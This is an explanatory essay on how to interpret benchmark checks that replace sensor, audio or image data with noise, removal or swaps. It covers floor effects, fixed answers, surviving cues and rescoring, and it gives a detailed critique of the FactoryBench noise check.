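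A tester could replace a robot's motor current with values that are plausible given its torque. The new values would keep any information about the current that torque reveals, so if the model had been inferring the load from the current, its score might hardly change. This method measures only what a variable adds to the others, so it can't show how much the model relies on information that they share.

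Swapping in real data from another item makes it much less likely that the score drops because the input looks strange. But the swapped data can still mislead the model, because they can support a different answer. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option items with the right data and 50% from the wording alone. If it bases its answers on swapped data that are equally likely to support any of the options, it will score 25%. The swap lowers the score by 55 points, although the right data had added only 30. If the tester also made sure that the swapped data always supported a wrong option, the score would fall further.

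Real data can distract a model even when it is unrelated to the question. When Li and colleagues added unrelated recordings, such as rain or animal calls, to text questions, some models did worse than they did with Gaussian noise. Silence also changed many answers, so it isn't a neutral substitute either.

Each replacement has its own side effects. If matched noise, a swap and removing the data all lower the score by about the same amount, it's reasonable to conclude that the real data helped. If noise lowers the score by 25 points and removing the data lowers it by 7, as on the description question, the tester should treat 7 points as the better estimate of what the data added.

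### A wrong method can produce the same drop

Even when the real data clearly helped, the model may have used them badly. In the earlier invented robot-arm item, the force stays near 2 newtons and briefly jumps to 14.8. Suppose a model has learned one rule: if the highest reading is more than three times the median, answer that the tool hit something once.

In the original series, the median is 2.2, so the rule gives the right answer. In the matched noise from the same example, the median is 4.15 and the highest reading is 11.0, so the rule no longer applies. The model's score falls, just as it would for a model that understood what had happened. But the rule cannot distinguish a single knock from repeated knocks or a slowly increasing load.

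Results on audio benchmarks show that a model can depend heavily on the audio and still often misinterpret it. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct and Gemini Pro 1.5 scored much lower when Sakshi and colleagues replaced the audio in *MMAU* with noise. When people reviewed a sample of each model's mistakes on the real audio, they attributed 55% and 64% of them, respectively, to misperceiving the sound. On the film clips in *MDAR*, GPT-4o Audio's score fell nearly to chance under noise. Li and colleagues used a language model to classify GPT-4o Audio's mistakes on the real clips, and about 87% were classified as reasoning errors. These figures describe only wrong answers, so they don't show how the models reached the right ones.

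A model may also need much less of the data than the question seems to require. Foo and colleagues split each clip into equal parts and tested the parts separately. On the *MMAU* music questions, the models averaged 47.1% without audio, 64.6% with half of a clip and 65.9% with all of it. Half of a clip gave 93% of the benefit of the full audio for music, and 65% for speech. A few seconds may be enough to recognise an instrument, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But a drop in score on such questions can't show that the model followed the music from beginning to end.

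Foo and colleagues also report that only 3.0% to 4.2% of the questions that needed audio needed the complete clip. This figure is probably too low, because they counted a question as answerable from one part if the model answered it correctly from any of the five parts. A model that guessed independently each time among four options would be right at least once for 76% of questions. Real models tend to repeat the same wrong answer, so the effect is likely to be smaller, but the model must have guessed correctly on some of the questions they counted as answerable from one part.

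To find out whether a model reads the data correctly, the tester can change them so that a different option becomes correct. For the robot arm, the new series might be:

2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0, 3.5, 4.2, 5.2, 6.6, 8.5, 11.0, 14.3

The force now builds up gradually, so the correct answer changes from B to C. The highest reading is still more than three times the median, so a model that uses the rule will keep answering B.

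## What an unchanged score shows

A model can score the same on noise as on real data for at least six reasons. The most obvious is that it ignored the numbers, but in some of the other cases it does use them. An equivalence test can establish that the score hardly changed, but not which of these reasons explains it.

| Explanation | What to check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The items can be answered without the data | Run the same model with the data removed | The score stays well above chance |
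| The model was already at chance | Compare its original score with chance, and with a stronger model's score on the same items | It had almost nothing to lose, and the stronger model does better |
| The noise kept what the question asks about | Recompute the correct answers from the noise, and try a replacement that changes more of them | Few answers change under noise, and the other replacement lowers the score |
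| The model gives one fixed answer | Count how often it chooses each option in both runs | Nearly all its responses are the same |
| Gains and losses cancel | Compare the two runs item by item | More items change than between two runs of the original |
| A cue survived | Scramble the suspected cue, or supply it alone | The score falls without the cue and holds up with nothing else |

More than one explanation may apply, and the explanation may vary by item. A tester can start by comparing the score with chance and counting the answers, since neither requires running the model again.

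### Items that don't need the data

A text-only run shows whether the model can answer without the data. Foo and colleagues compared each item's result with and without audio. On *MMAU*, their eight models on average got 39.5% of items right both times and 29.1% right only with the audio. Their average total scores were 68.6% with audio and 44.6% without, so they must have got about 5% of items right only without the audio and about 26% wrong both times.

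If a model answers an item correctly with both the real audio and noise, it didn't need the audio, but it may still have used the audio when it was there. The audio and the question's wording can lead to the same answer. To tell which one the model used, the tester needs items where the two point to different answers.

The score on a text-only run depends on the prompt. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average, a figure that includes lucky guesses. Accuracy fell markedly when the researchers told the models that there was no image and asked them to guess. In the tests on animal sounds described earlier, telling the models that the audio was missing raised accuracy, because some models otherwise gave hardly any valid answers.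 It's safest to try both prompts and use the higher score.

How the items were written also makes a large difference. *MMTS-BENCH* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write questions about real time series and measured accuracy without the series. Accuracy was about 57% on questions written from a single prompt, where guessing would give 37.5%. It fell to 44% with a more structured three-stage process and to 35% after expert review. If a model scored well above chance on the reviewed questions and replacing the series with noise didn't change its score, the wording would no longer be a likely explanation.

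### Models with nothing to lose

GPT-4.1 scored 3.8% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (*The Illusion of Robustness*, 2026) put thousands of made-up words in front of the questions, its score changed by only 0.2 points. They warn that small changes on this test can partly reflect a floor effect, because a model that is nearly always wrong has few right answers to lose.

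The same problem arises just above chance. A model that scores 28% on four-option items is 3 points above chance, so its score can fall by only 3 points if noise makes it guess. If 30% of its answers switch between right and wrong, a tester would need about 2,600 items for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. On the first level of questions in *FactoryBench*, most of the models in the noise check scored below chance even with the real data, so the lack of a drop there is little evidence of whether they could read the data.

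### The same answer every time

A model that gives one answer to every item will score the same on any data. Its score equals that answer's share of the gold answers, which can be well above chance. If 90% of the machines in a benchmark are healthy, a model that always answers "healthy" will score 90% on both real data and noise.

Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested a small model called Laya on questions about a text that no longer contained the evidence. On a five-option question about hardware failures, it gave the same answer 98.1% of the time and scored 25%, above the 20% expected from guessing. On a three-option question about sentiment, it gave one answer 90.7% of the time and also scored 25%, below the 33% expected from guessing. A fixed answer can therefore look like weak ability or like a systematic mistake, depending on which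 answer the model chooses.

The simplest check is to measure the share of responses that went to the most common answer. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) reports this share for a model that sorts tissue images into nine classes. With two of the prompts, the model chose the same class for 98 or 99 of 100 images and scored 11%, the same as guessing. With another prompt, its most common class received 22% of responses and the model scored 40%. These were small pilots of 100 images each, but the difference is large.

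It also helps to calculate balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each gold answer. The model that calls every machine healthy gets 100% on the healthy ones and 0% on the faulty ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

### Changes that cancel out

In *When Silence Matters*, Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni-3B school maths problems as text, with and without five seconds of silent audio. It scored 79.15% both times, but 10.2% of its answers changed between right and wrong, half in each direction.

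Silence contains nothing about a maths problem, so these changes can't mean that the model learned anything from it. Similarly, if answers change when noise replaces the data, the data affected the responses, but the tester doesn't yet know whether the model had been using the data sensibly.

Some answers would also have changed with no difference in the input. To estimate how many, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang ran each question 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without them. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores in two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 13 points on average through luck alone. The researchers repeatedly drew pairs of sets from the runs without the made-up words, calculated the average difference, and subtracted it from the difference they had observed between runs with and without the words. GPT-4.1's overall score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge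 test, stayed at 78.0%. After the correction, its score on a single question still changed by 4.3 points on average, and among the worst-affected tenth of questions it fell by 19.7 points.

### Cues hidden in the noise

If the score stays the same when noise replaces the data but falls when the tester removes the data, the noise probably contains something that helps the model answer. This may be the property the question asks about, or a cue the tester overlooked.

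In *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found an overlooked cue in systems that identify words from a listener's brain activity. The systems ranked 50 words, and a ranking counted as correct if the right word was in the top ten, so guessing would score 20%. The systems scored 63.7% on brain recordings and 63.2% on Gaussian noise.

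The input for each word was a three-second window starting half a second before the word. If the next word began 0.3 seconds later, the two windows shared 2.7 seconds of identical noise. A model could infer the first word's length from this overlap, and that length narrows down what the word can be.

The researchers tested this explanation by filling each window with a single number, the length of the word. The systems still scored 60.9%, compared with 21.6% when every window contained the same constant. Shifting each window by a random amount, which disrupts the overlap, lowered the scores on both brain recordings and noise.

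### Four systems and seven versions of each item

For time series, Chen and colleagues provide the most useful comparisons. They collected 2,600 items from ten public sources, covering forecasting (605 items), recognising patterns (623), comparing series (517), diagnosing causes (395), detecting anomalies (285) and choosing decisions (175). Four systems answered every item in its original form and in six altered forms, including one that replaced the series with matched Gaussian noise and one that removed it. They marked all the responses against the original gold answers.

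These are the accuracies in per cent for every task except forecasting:

| Task and system | Original | Noise | Removed | Swap | Shuffle | Constant | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparisons** | | | | | | | |
| TimeOmni-1 | 58.8 | 59.4 | 50.9 | 55.5 | 57.1 | 35.8 | 38.5 |
| ChatTS | 54.9 | 48.7 | 46.2 | 46.9 | 49.3 | 31.9 | 26.3 |
| Time-MQA | 46.8 | 47.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 44.5 | 29.0 | 25.5 |
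| TimeOmni-VL | 53.0 | 44.7 | 35.6 | 35.2 | 53.3 | 26.9 | 19.7 |
| **Patterns** | | | | | | | |
| TimeOmni-1 | 60.5 | 44.1 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| ChatTS | 59.9 | 45.8 | 59.2 | 59.1 | 48.2 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Time-MQA | 55.1 | 50.1 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 51.9 | 33.1 | 33.2 |
| TimeOmni-VL | 58.4 | 51.2 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 18.6 | 19.4 |
| **Anomalies** | | | | | | | |
| TimeOmni-1 | 60.7 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 55.4 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
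| ChatTS | 62.5 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 68.9 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| Time-MQA | 64.9 | 56.1 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 65.5 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| TimeOmni-VL | 70.9 | 46.7 | 45.6 | 47.0 | 56.5 | 46.3 | 45.6 |
| **Causes** | | | | | | | |
| TimeOmni-1 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 27.9 | 25.3 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 21.3 |
| ChatTS | 28.4 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 28.9 |
| Time-MQA | 27.2 | 27.3 | 19.2 | 23.3 | 25.6 | 24.6 | 17.0 |
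| TimeOmni-VL | 33.4 | 30.1 | 29.6 | 26.6 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 19.8 |
| **Decisions** | | | | | | | |
| TimeOmni-1 | 43.4 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 34.3 | 23.4 | 26.3 | 29.2 |
| ChatTS | 26.1 | 24.6 | 26.3 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| Time-MQA | 26.2 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 27.4 | 20.6 |
| TimeOmni-VL | 49.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 | 42.9 | 23.4 | 30.3 | 26.3 |

### Where the noise kept the answer

On the comparison questions, TimeOmni-1 scored slightly higher with noise (59.4%) than with the real series (58.8%). Removing the series lowered its score by 8 points, and replacing each series with its mean lowered it by 23. A tester who had only the noise and real-series scores might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the series.

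Matched noise roughly preserves each series' level and spread, and some of the comparison questions ask which series has the higher level or larger spread. Chen and colleagues could recompute the exact answer for 134 comparison questions, about a quarter of the total. Under noise, the correct answer changed for only 18 of them. Because responses are still scored against the original answers, a model that read every series perfectly would lose about 13 points on these 134 questions. A model that reads the data can therefore still score high under noise. The proportion may be different for the other questions, so this may be only part of the reason that TimeOmni-1's score didn't fall.

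The forecasting result is similar. The researchers measured accuracy by mean absolute scaled error, which is the average error divided by that of a simple reference forecast, so lower is better. Time-MQA's error was 2.258 with the real history and 2.260 with noise, but rose to 12.7 with zeros and 38.2 with no series. The model evidently needed the general level of the series, which the noise supplied, but seems to have gained little from the order of the values.

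All three systems that produced usable forecasts did better when a constant replaced the history. TimeOmni-1's error fell from 1.739 to 1.321. With a constant, nearly all the forecasts moved closer to the historical mean, which was often a better prediction than the system's forecast from the real series.

Results on the questions about causes are harder to interpret. Replacing the series with noise left three of the four systems within a point of their original scores, which ranged from 27% to 34% and may be close to chance. But TimeOmni-1 fell by 8 points when the series came from another item, so the noise may have kept something that helped it, such as the average level. ChatTS did best with no series, which is more consistent with guessing or using the wording of the questions.

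### Where removal made no difference

ChatTS scored 59.9% on the pattern questions with the real series, 59.2% with no series and 45.8% with noise. It did almost as well without the series as with it, so the drop with noise does not show that it depended heavily on the data.

ChatTS may have read the noise correctly. If a question asks which trend a series follows, "none" could be the right answer for noise and still count as wrong. The noise might also have disrupted the model in some other way. Constants and zeros, which also have no pattern, lowered its score to 23.8%, while a real series from another item left it at 59.1%. ChatTS may answer mainly from the question's wording unless the series plainly has no pattern.

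However, many individual answers changed even though the totals were similar. When the researchers removed the series, 30.5% of ChatTS's answers to the pattern questions changed. About 14.1% of items went from right to wrong, 12.8% went from wrong to right, and the other changed answers went from one wrong answer to another. TimeOmni-VL changed 48.0% of its answers, while its score rose by only 0.6 points. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

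The changed answers also make it less certain that ChatTS's score stayed the same. About 27% of the 623 items switched between right and wrong, so the 90% interval for the score change runs from roughly −4.1 to +2.7 points. This result would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin but narrowly fail one with a 4-point margin.

Noise doesn't always do more damage than removal. Time-MQA lost 5 points on the pattern questions under noise and 11 without the series.

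### Where every answer was the same

With the series removed, every system gave a single answer to all 285 anomaly questions. TimeOmni-1, Time-MQA and TimeOmni-VL always answered "normal" and scored 45.6%, because 130 of the series were normal. ChatTS always answered "anomalous" and scored 54.4%, because the other 155 were anomalous. The gap of almost 9 points reflects only which label each system repeated.

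The item-by-item results also show that only 25 of ChatTS's answers changed when the researchers removed the series. Without the series it always answered "anomalous", so it must have given that answer for 260 of the 285 real series too. It answered "normal" for the other 25 and was right about 24 of them. Its original score of 62.5% therefore came mostly from answering "anomalous", as it did with no data, and its balanced accuracy was about 59%.

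This helps explain why the score dropped only slightly under noise, from 62.5% to 58.6%. ChatTS rarely told normal and anomalous series apart even on the real data, although its few "normal" answers were nearly always right.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A model's explanation is often unreliable evidence of where its answer came from. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to check the explanations that TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL gave for their answers on the original data. The series supported only about half of the numerical claims. A stricter test checked whether each explanation's factual premises were supported, and 2.1% of TimeOmni-1's explanations and 11.2% of TimeOmni-VL's passed.

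The reasoning was valid in 27% and 34% of the explanations, even allowing for false premises. In one case, TimeOmni-1 correctly calculated that two series had ranges of 14 and about 7.29, then chose the second as the larger. The correct ranges would give a tester good evidence that the model had used the data, but its answer was wrong.

TimeOmni-VL's explanations agreed with its final answers 92% of the time, but agreement doesn't reliably show that the reasoning is sound. An explanation can also describe data the model never received. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about missing images, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

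Confidence scores may not help either. Laya's average confidence was 0.57 both when the input included the evidence and when the evidence had been cut off.

### Scoring against the new answer

If the substituted numbers imply a definite answer that differs from the original one, the tester can score the response against both answers. A response that matches the new answer is a *correct update*, one that matches the old answer is a *stale answer*, and any other response is some other error.

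Suppose series A has a range of 14 and series B has a range of 7, so the gold answer to "which has the larger range?" is A. After substitution, A has a range of 6 and B has a range of 9. Ordinary scoring would mark B wrong, even though B is now correct.

Chen and colleagues rescored the 134 comparison questions in this way for shuffling, noise, swaps, constants and zeros. One swap was unusable, which left 669 pairs of a question and a replacement. The correct answer changed in 327 of them. TimeOmni-1's accuracy on all 669 was 41.6% against the old answers and 72.8% against the new ones, so many apparent failures were reasonable responses to the replacement data.

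The table gives the number of correct updates, stale answers and other errors, in that order, for the pairs whose answer changed:

| System | Noise (18 pairs) | Swap (67 pairs) | All five (327 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeOmni-1 | 11 / 5 / 2 | 42 / 16 / 9 | 258 / 49 / 20 |
| ChatTS | 6 / 5 / 7 | 45 / 11 / 11 | 271 / 20 / 36 |
| Time-MQA | 8 / 5 / 5 | 30 / 18 / 19 | 166 / 59 / 102 |
| TimeOmni-VL | 6 / 4 / 8 | 42 / 12 / 13 | 255 / 18 / 54 |

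The totals in the last column overstate how well the models read the data. Constants and zeros account for 233 of the 327 pairs, and they often make the two series equal in whatever the question asks about, so a model may only need to notice that there is no difference. The swaps are a better test of reading because both the old and the new series are real. On the swaps, all four systems gave more correct updates than stale answers, but Time-MQA updated correctly less than half the time.

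The noise samples are too small to rank the systems. TimeOmni-1 made 11 correct updates out of 18 (61%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 80%), and ChatTS made 6 out of 18 (33%, about 16% to 56%). When the researchers reran Time-MQA for another comparison, using a fixed version of its base model, it made 3 correct updates on noise instead of 8.

That comparison measured the effect of Time-MQA's specialised training. Correct updates rose from 56 of 327 before the training to 144 after it, and stale answers fell from 142 to 54. But the entire improvement came from constants and zeros. With swaps, correct updates went from 19 to 20, and with noise they fell from 6 to 3. The training seems to have made the model better at handling series with no variation, but there is little sign that it got better at comparing real ones.

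Stale answers can be much more common when a question has a familiar answer. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers edited images to change the correct count, for example by altering the number of legs on an animal. Qwen-3B had answered 138 of the 197 original images correctly, and it repeated its original answer for 131 of those 138 after the edit. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports a similar failure with questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?". Five models scored 100% on the original images and averaged 25% on the altered ones.

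The models may well have used the picture to recognise the animal, then answered from facts learned in training. Replacing the picture with noise would remove the whole animal, so the score could fall even if the models had never counted its legs. The edited images keep the animal recognisable and change only the number of legs.

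## The FactoryBench check as a worked case

*FactoryBench* has 69,691 questions about recordings from industrial robots. The robots include a UR3, a light arm designed to work next to people, and a KUKA KR10, a conventional factory arm. The researchers published the paper in May 2026 and revised it in October. They ran their noise-substitution check early in the project and describe it in an appendix.

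The questions come from 21 templates at four levels. The first three levels follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which separates observing what happens, predicting the effect of an intervention and working out what would have happened if something had been different. The researchers added a fourth level for deciding what to do.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
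| 1 | State | At which timestamp does the screwing phase begin? |
| 2 | Intervention | The robot is colliding with a cardboard object. How fast will joint 3 be moving 68 milliseconds from now? |
| 3 | Counterfactual | If the arm had hit a foam object at a given moment, where would joint 2 have been 100 milliseconds later? |
| 4 | Decision | Is anything wrong with the machine? If so, what is the cause, and how should an engineer fix it? |

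The gold answers at Level 3 are approximate. To find out what would have happened if a fault had occurred, the researchers repeated the robot's task three to five times, caused the fault at a chosen moment, and kept the run that had most resembled the original up to that moment. The gold answer comes from that run, so even a perfect reader of the original recording may not be able to work it out exactly.

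At Level 4, models answer in their own words. Three language models grade each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and the median grade is the answer's score. These scores are not corrected for guessing.

### How the researchers built the noisy items

The FactoryBench check used 400 items, 100 from each level, and paired each with a noisy copy. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5.1 and Mistral Large 3 each answered both versions. In the noisy copy, every column of decimal numbers kept its first real value, and a random walk from that value replaced the rest. Some questions ask the model to put short segments of signal in order, and the numbers in those segments were replaced in the same way. The questions, the other options and the gold answers stayed the same.

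The steps of the walk had a standard deviation of 0.5 in every channel, whatever its unit and however much it normally varies. After 100 steps, such a walk has typically drifted about 5 units from its start. On the KUKA arm, that means very different things for different channels:

| Channel | Unit | What a drift of 5 units looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Tool position | millimetres | The arm hardly moves |
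| Joint angle | degrees | The joint turns slightly, in small jerks |
| Motor temperature | kelvin | The level is plausible, but the readings jump from row to row |
| Gripper rotation speed | radians per second | The gripper spins at nearly a full turn per second |

Because the noise isn't matched to each channel's spread, the check removes almost all the variation from some channels and adds large swings to others, and either change could cause a drop in score.

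The researchers replaced only decimal numbers, so several cues also remained in the data, including the labels for the task phase and the fault. A model can find the start of the screwing phase from the row where the phase label changes.

Each segment in the ordering questions keeps its own first value, which is a less obvious cue. If the tool starts the four segments at 0, 120, 250 and 380 millimetres, a few millimetres of noise won't hide that order.

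### The scores

These are the scores in per cent from the October version, listed as the original score, the noisy score and the change in brackets. For Levels 1 to 3, guessing scores 0 on average.

| Level | Mistral Large 3 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 → 2.5 (+3.7) | 2.8 → 3.5 (+0.7) | −12.7 → −8.7 (+4.0) | −15.7 → −16.5 (−0.8) |
| 2 | −0.7 → −1.6 (−0.9) | 7.2 → −4.8 (−12.0) | 2.1 → 4.5 (+2.4) | −1.7 → −5.1 (−3.4) |
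| 3 | 17.9 → −0.2 (−18.1) | 12.6 → −2.6 (−15.2) | 8.6 → −5.6 (−14.2) | 5.3 → −2.8 (−8.1) |
| 4 | 0.0 → 0.0 (0.0) | 7.6 → 0.0 (−7.6) | 0.5 → 0.0 (−0.5) | 3.5 → 0.0 (−3.5) |

The researchers take the flat scores at Level 1 as a sign that models can answer many of those items from the wording, the options and the remaining labels. At Level 2, they say the two models that read the signals best lost points, while the weaker ones stayed flat. They find the falls at Level 3 the most informative because the answers there depend on how the signal develops over time. At Level 4, they explain that GPT-5.1 had scored only by recognising healthy machines, which it could no longer do.

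### How large the errors are

The researchers give no error bars, but a rough estimate is possible for a model that guesses. On a four-option item, the corrected score is 1 with probability 1/4 and −1/3 with probability 3/4, so its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac14 \times 1^2 + \tfrac34 \times \left(\tfrac13\right)^2} = 0.577.$$

Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 5.8 points for a score on 100 items. Ranking items have less variation. A random ordering of four segments puts one in the right place on average, with a standard deviation of one, and each correct place is worth a third of a point after correction. The same calculation for each format gives:

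| Answer format | Standard error of a score on 100 guessed items |
|---|---|
| Choice of three options | 7.1 points |
| Choice of four options | 5.8 points |
| One number | 5.1 points |
| Four true/false statements | 5.0 points |
| Ranking of four segments | 3.3 points |

If the early items had roughly the same mix of formats as the released benchmark, most scores at Levels 1 to 3 have a standard error of 5 to 6 points. The standard error of a change between two scores is about 7 to 8 points if the model's answers to the two versions are unrelated. A paired standard error would probably be smaller, but calculating it requires the results for each item.

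These estimates also leave out the effects of shared templates and of the particular noise drawn, since the researchers describe only one noisy copy of each item.

### Level 1: flat, but near chance

All four changes at Level 1 are smaller than one standard error. A floor effect fits these results at least as well as the researchers' explanation that the models didn't need the sensor readings to answer. If they didn't need the readings, at least one model should have scored well above chance, and none did. The highest of the eight scores is +3.5, and two of the models were well below zero in both versions.

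The explanation probably seemed more plausible in May, when the first version of the paper used a different correction that set every negative item score to zero. A wrong answer was not penalized, so guessing on four-option items averaged 25% instead of 0. For the other formats, guessing averaged between 12.5% (ranking) and 33.3% (three options). The Level 1 scores in that version were all between 15% and 25%, with or without the noise. A model could get these scores by guessing, although they look like a modest ability that doesn't depend on the data. In October the researchers stopped setting negative scores to zero but kept the explanation.

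They may still be right about some of the items, because an average near zero can combine questions that models answer well with questions that they always get wrong. If half the items always scored −1/3, the other half would have to average +1/3 for the overall average to be zero, and that would be good evidence of cues in those items.

In the released dataset, one Level 1 template asks for a future sensor value, but its items lack the margin of error that the scorer needs, so the scorer accepts only an almost exact match. Two specialised forecasting models, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM-2.5, got raw scores of 64% and 67% on this template with the intended margin and about 3% without it. If the early items had the same defect, every model would score about −1/3 on them, whatever data it was given. That could explain why Haiku and DeepSeek scored below chance. It could also have hidden a good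 score on the phase questions, which still had their labels. Scores for each template would show whether this happened, but the researchers report only the totals.

### Level 2: one large drop

GPT-5.1's score fell by 12 points at Level 2, about one and a half standard errors. The model may have used the data, but this result alone is weak evidence that it did.

The other three models changed by less than 4 points. The researchers count DeepSeek as one of the two models best at reading the signals and describe its 3.4-point fall as substantial, but their table doesn't seem to support either claim. DeepSeek had the lowest original score of the four models at both Level 2 (−1.7) and Level 3, and a 3.4-point change is well within the error.

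Some Level 2 items may also be easy to answer without the readings. In the example about the cardboard object, the correct speed is −0.27 and the scorer accepts anything within 2.42 of it. A model that answers "0" because robot joints are often nearly still gets full marks, and it would give the same answer if noise replaced the readings.

### Level 3: the best evidence that models used the data

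At Level 3, all four models' scores fell by 8 to 18 points and ended slightly below zero. Their original scores were also higher here than at the first two levels, so they had more room to fall. The researchers describe these original scores as clearly above chance, which is fair for Mistral (17.9) and GPT-5.1 (12.6) but doubtful for Haiku (8.6) and DeepSeek (5.3), because the standard error is about 5 points.

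With the released mix of formats, the standard error of each change is about 6.7 points. The falls for Haiku, GPT-5.1 and Mistral are then individually significant at the 5% level. Only Mistral's remains significant after Holm's correction for the four comparisons, and none would remain significant after a correction for all sixteen results in the table.

The evidence is clearer for the four models together, whose scores fall by an average of 13.9 points. The standard error of this average is about 3.4 points if the models' changes are independent, and 6.7 if all four models tend to gain and lose on the same items. The average fall is at least two standard errors from zero in either case, so it is probably real.

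This doesn't show that the models reasoned about alternative histories, because a model can do well on many of these questions by assuming that the signal will continue as before. The linear regression that scored +37.2% on trajectory questions did this. It doesn't model collisions, but it would presumably also lose most of that score if a random walk replaced the signal.

On another Level 3 template, the regression scored −17.8%, while language models in the main evaluation scored between +19.7% and +63.4%. A drop on those questions would be more interesting, because simple extrapolation can't explain the original scores.

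The size of the fall is also less certain than it appears from the table. In the May version, Haiku's Level 3 score fell by only 1.9 points, from 6.3% to 4.4%, compared with 14.2 points in October. Removing the floor explains much of the difference, but not all of it. Allowing negative item scores can only lower an average, yet Haiku's score on the original data rose from 6.3% to 8.6%, so something else must also have changed, such as the set of items or the treatment of unreadable answers.

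### Level 4: faults in the noise

GPT-5.1 scored 7.6% on the original Level 4 items and 0% on the noisy ones. The researchers read the grading notes and found that nearly all its points on the original items came from correctly saying that a healthy machine had no anomaly. When noise replaced those recordings, the model reported faults, and the graders marked it wrong because the gold answer was still "no anomaly".

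*FactoryBench* says that GPT-5.1 "hallucinates faults" on these items. That seems unfair, because the paper defines a fault as a gap between how the machine responds and how it should, and using separate random walks for commanded and measured positions creates such a gap. After 100 steps, the two positions are typically about 7 units further apart than at the start, and an engineer who saw this in a real log would have good reason to stop the robot.

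The fall is evidence that GPT-5.1's answers depended on the numbers, even though it involves few items. A score of 7.6% corresponds to seven or eight correct answers. If all of them became wrong and no others became right, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 1% to 2% of the time. But the fall is not evidence that GPT-5.1 read the data badly, since an expert given the same data would probably also report a fault.

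The Level 4 figures contain some unexplained discrepancies. A hundred items graded 0, 0.5 or 1 can only average to a multiple of 0.5%, so 7.6% means either that some answers are missing or that the early check used another scale. The researchers also write that the other three models scored no more than 0.5% in either version, but their table lists DeepSeek at 3.5% on the original items. DeepSeek's score rose to 4.0% under noise in the May version but fell to zero in the October one. The change of correction can't explain this difference, because Level 4 scores aren't corrected.

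GPT-5.1 wasn't especially good at recognising healthy machines either. In the May version's main evaluation, it answered 1,011 troubleshooting questions and correctly said "no anomaly" for 33% of the healthy recordings. These answers made up 92% of its perfect scores, which implies that roughly 400 of the questions were about healthy machines. A model that always answered "no anomaly" would therefore have scored about 40%, compared with GPT-5.1's 17.4%.

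The opposite tendency, always reporting an anomaly, may explain some of the zeros in the table. When the researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, whether recordings showed an anomaly, it answered yes every time. Such a model will get every healthy machine wrong, whether or not noise replaces the recordings, and it will score zero on the faulty ones unless it also names the right cause.

### Can an expert answer from the data?

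The researchers were concerned that the items with little or no drop might look too easy, so they tried to show that the answers were in the signals. In one test, a robotics expert answered 60 questions from Levels 1 to 3. The expert could use any software except a language model, and spent two working days on building tools and answering. These are raw scores, without a correction for guessing, next to those of the best language model at each level:

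| Level | Items | Expert | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 96.2% | 71.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| 2 | 37 | 98.0% | 66.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| 3 | 10 | 62.5% | 67.5% (DeepSeek V3.2) |

The results at Levels 1 and 2 are good evidence that a competent engineer can answer most of these questions when given the data. But the expert also saw the wording and the options, and nobody tested how well the expert would have done with those alone. Giving a second expert the noisy versions would have tested this directly.

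The expert's success makes a floor effect at Level 1 more plausible, because it shows that the signals can contain usable information even when weaker models fail to extract it. At Level 3, where the noise check gives the best evidence that models use the data, the expert got only 3 of 10 items exactly right. These results are compatible, since the models may have been getting partial credit from simple extrapolation, and ten items are too few to rank anyone.

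The researchers also compared recordings of healthy KUKA arms with recordings in which an elastic rope pulled on the arm. The distributions of several sensor readings clearly differed. But the comparison covers only one of 27 kinds of fault, on one robot. The items that the noise check left in doubt were mainly at Level 1. A shift caused by a rope has little bearing on the many Level 1 questions about normal operation, such as when a phase begins or what a reading will be in half a second.

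The researchers made a broader comparison when they studied what Qwen3-4B represents internally. As a baseline, they trained a simple classifier on five statistics for each channel: the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and last value. It correctly classified recordings as healthy or faulty 83% of the time, while always answering "healthy" would have been right about 62% of the time. This result also shows that the data contain evidence of faults. Repeating the check with matched Gaussian noise might leave much of that evidence in place, because the noise would preserve two of the five statistics.

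### An old check on a benchmark that has changed

The check predates the released benchmark. Its series were much longer than the 32 to 77 rows of most released items, and the researchers say that this lowered every model's score, which would have made a floor effect more likely. Its Level 1 included questions on ranking signals by severity, but the released Level 1 has no ranking questions. Of its four models, only GPT-5.1 and Mistral Large 3 are also in the main evaluation, which replaced the other two with newer models and added two sizes of Qwen3.

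There is no sign that the check was rerun. The October paper still presents the early check, with a new scale. In mid-June 2026, the file history of *FactoryBench* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, contained only the initial release, and the benchmark's discussion page was empty.

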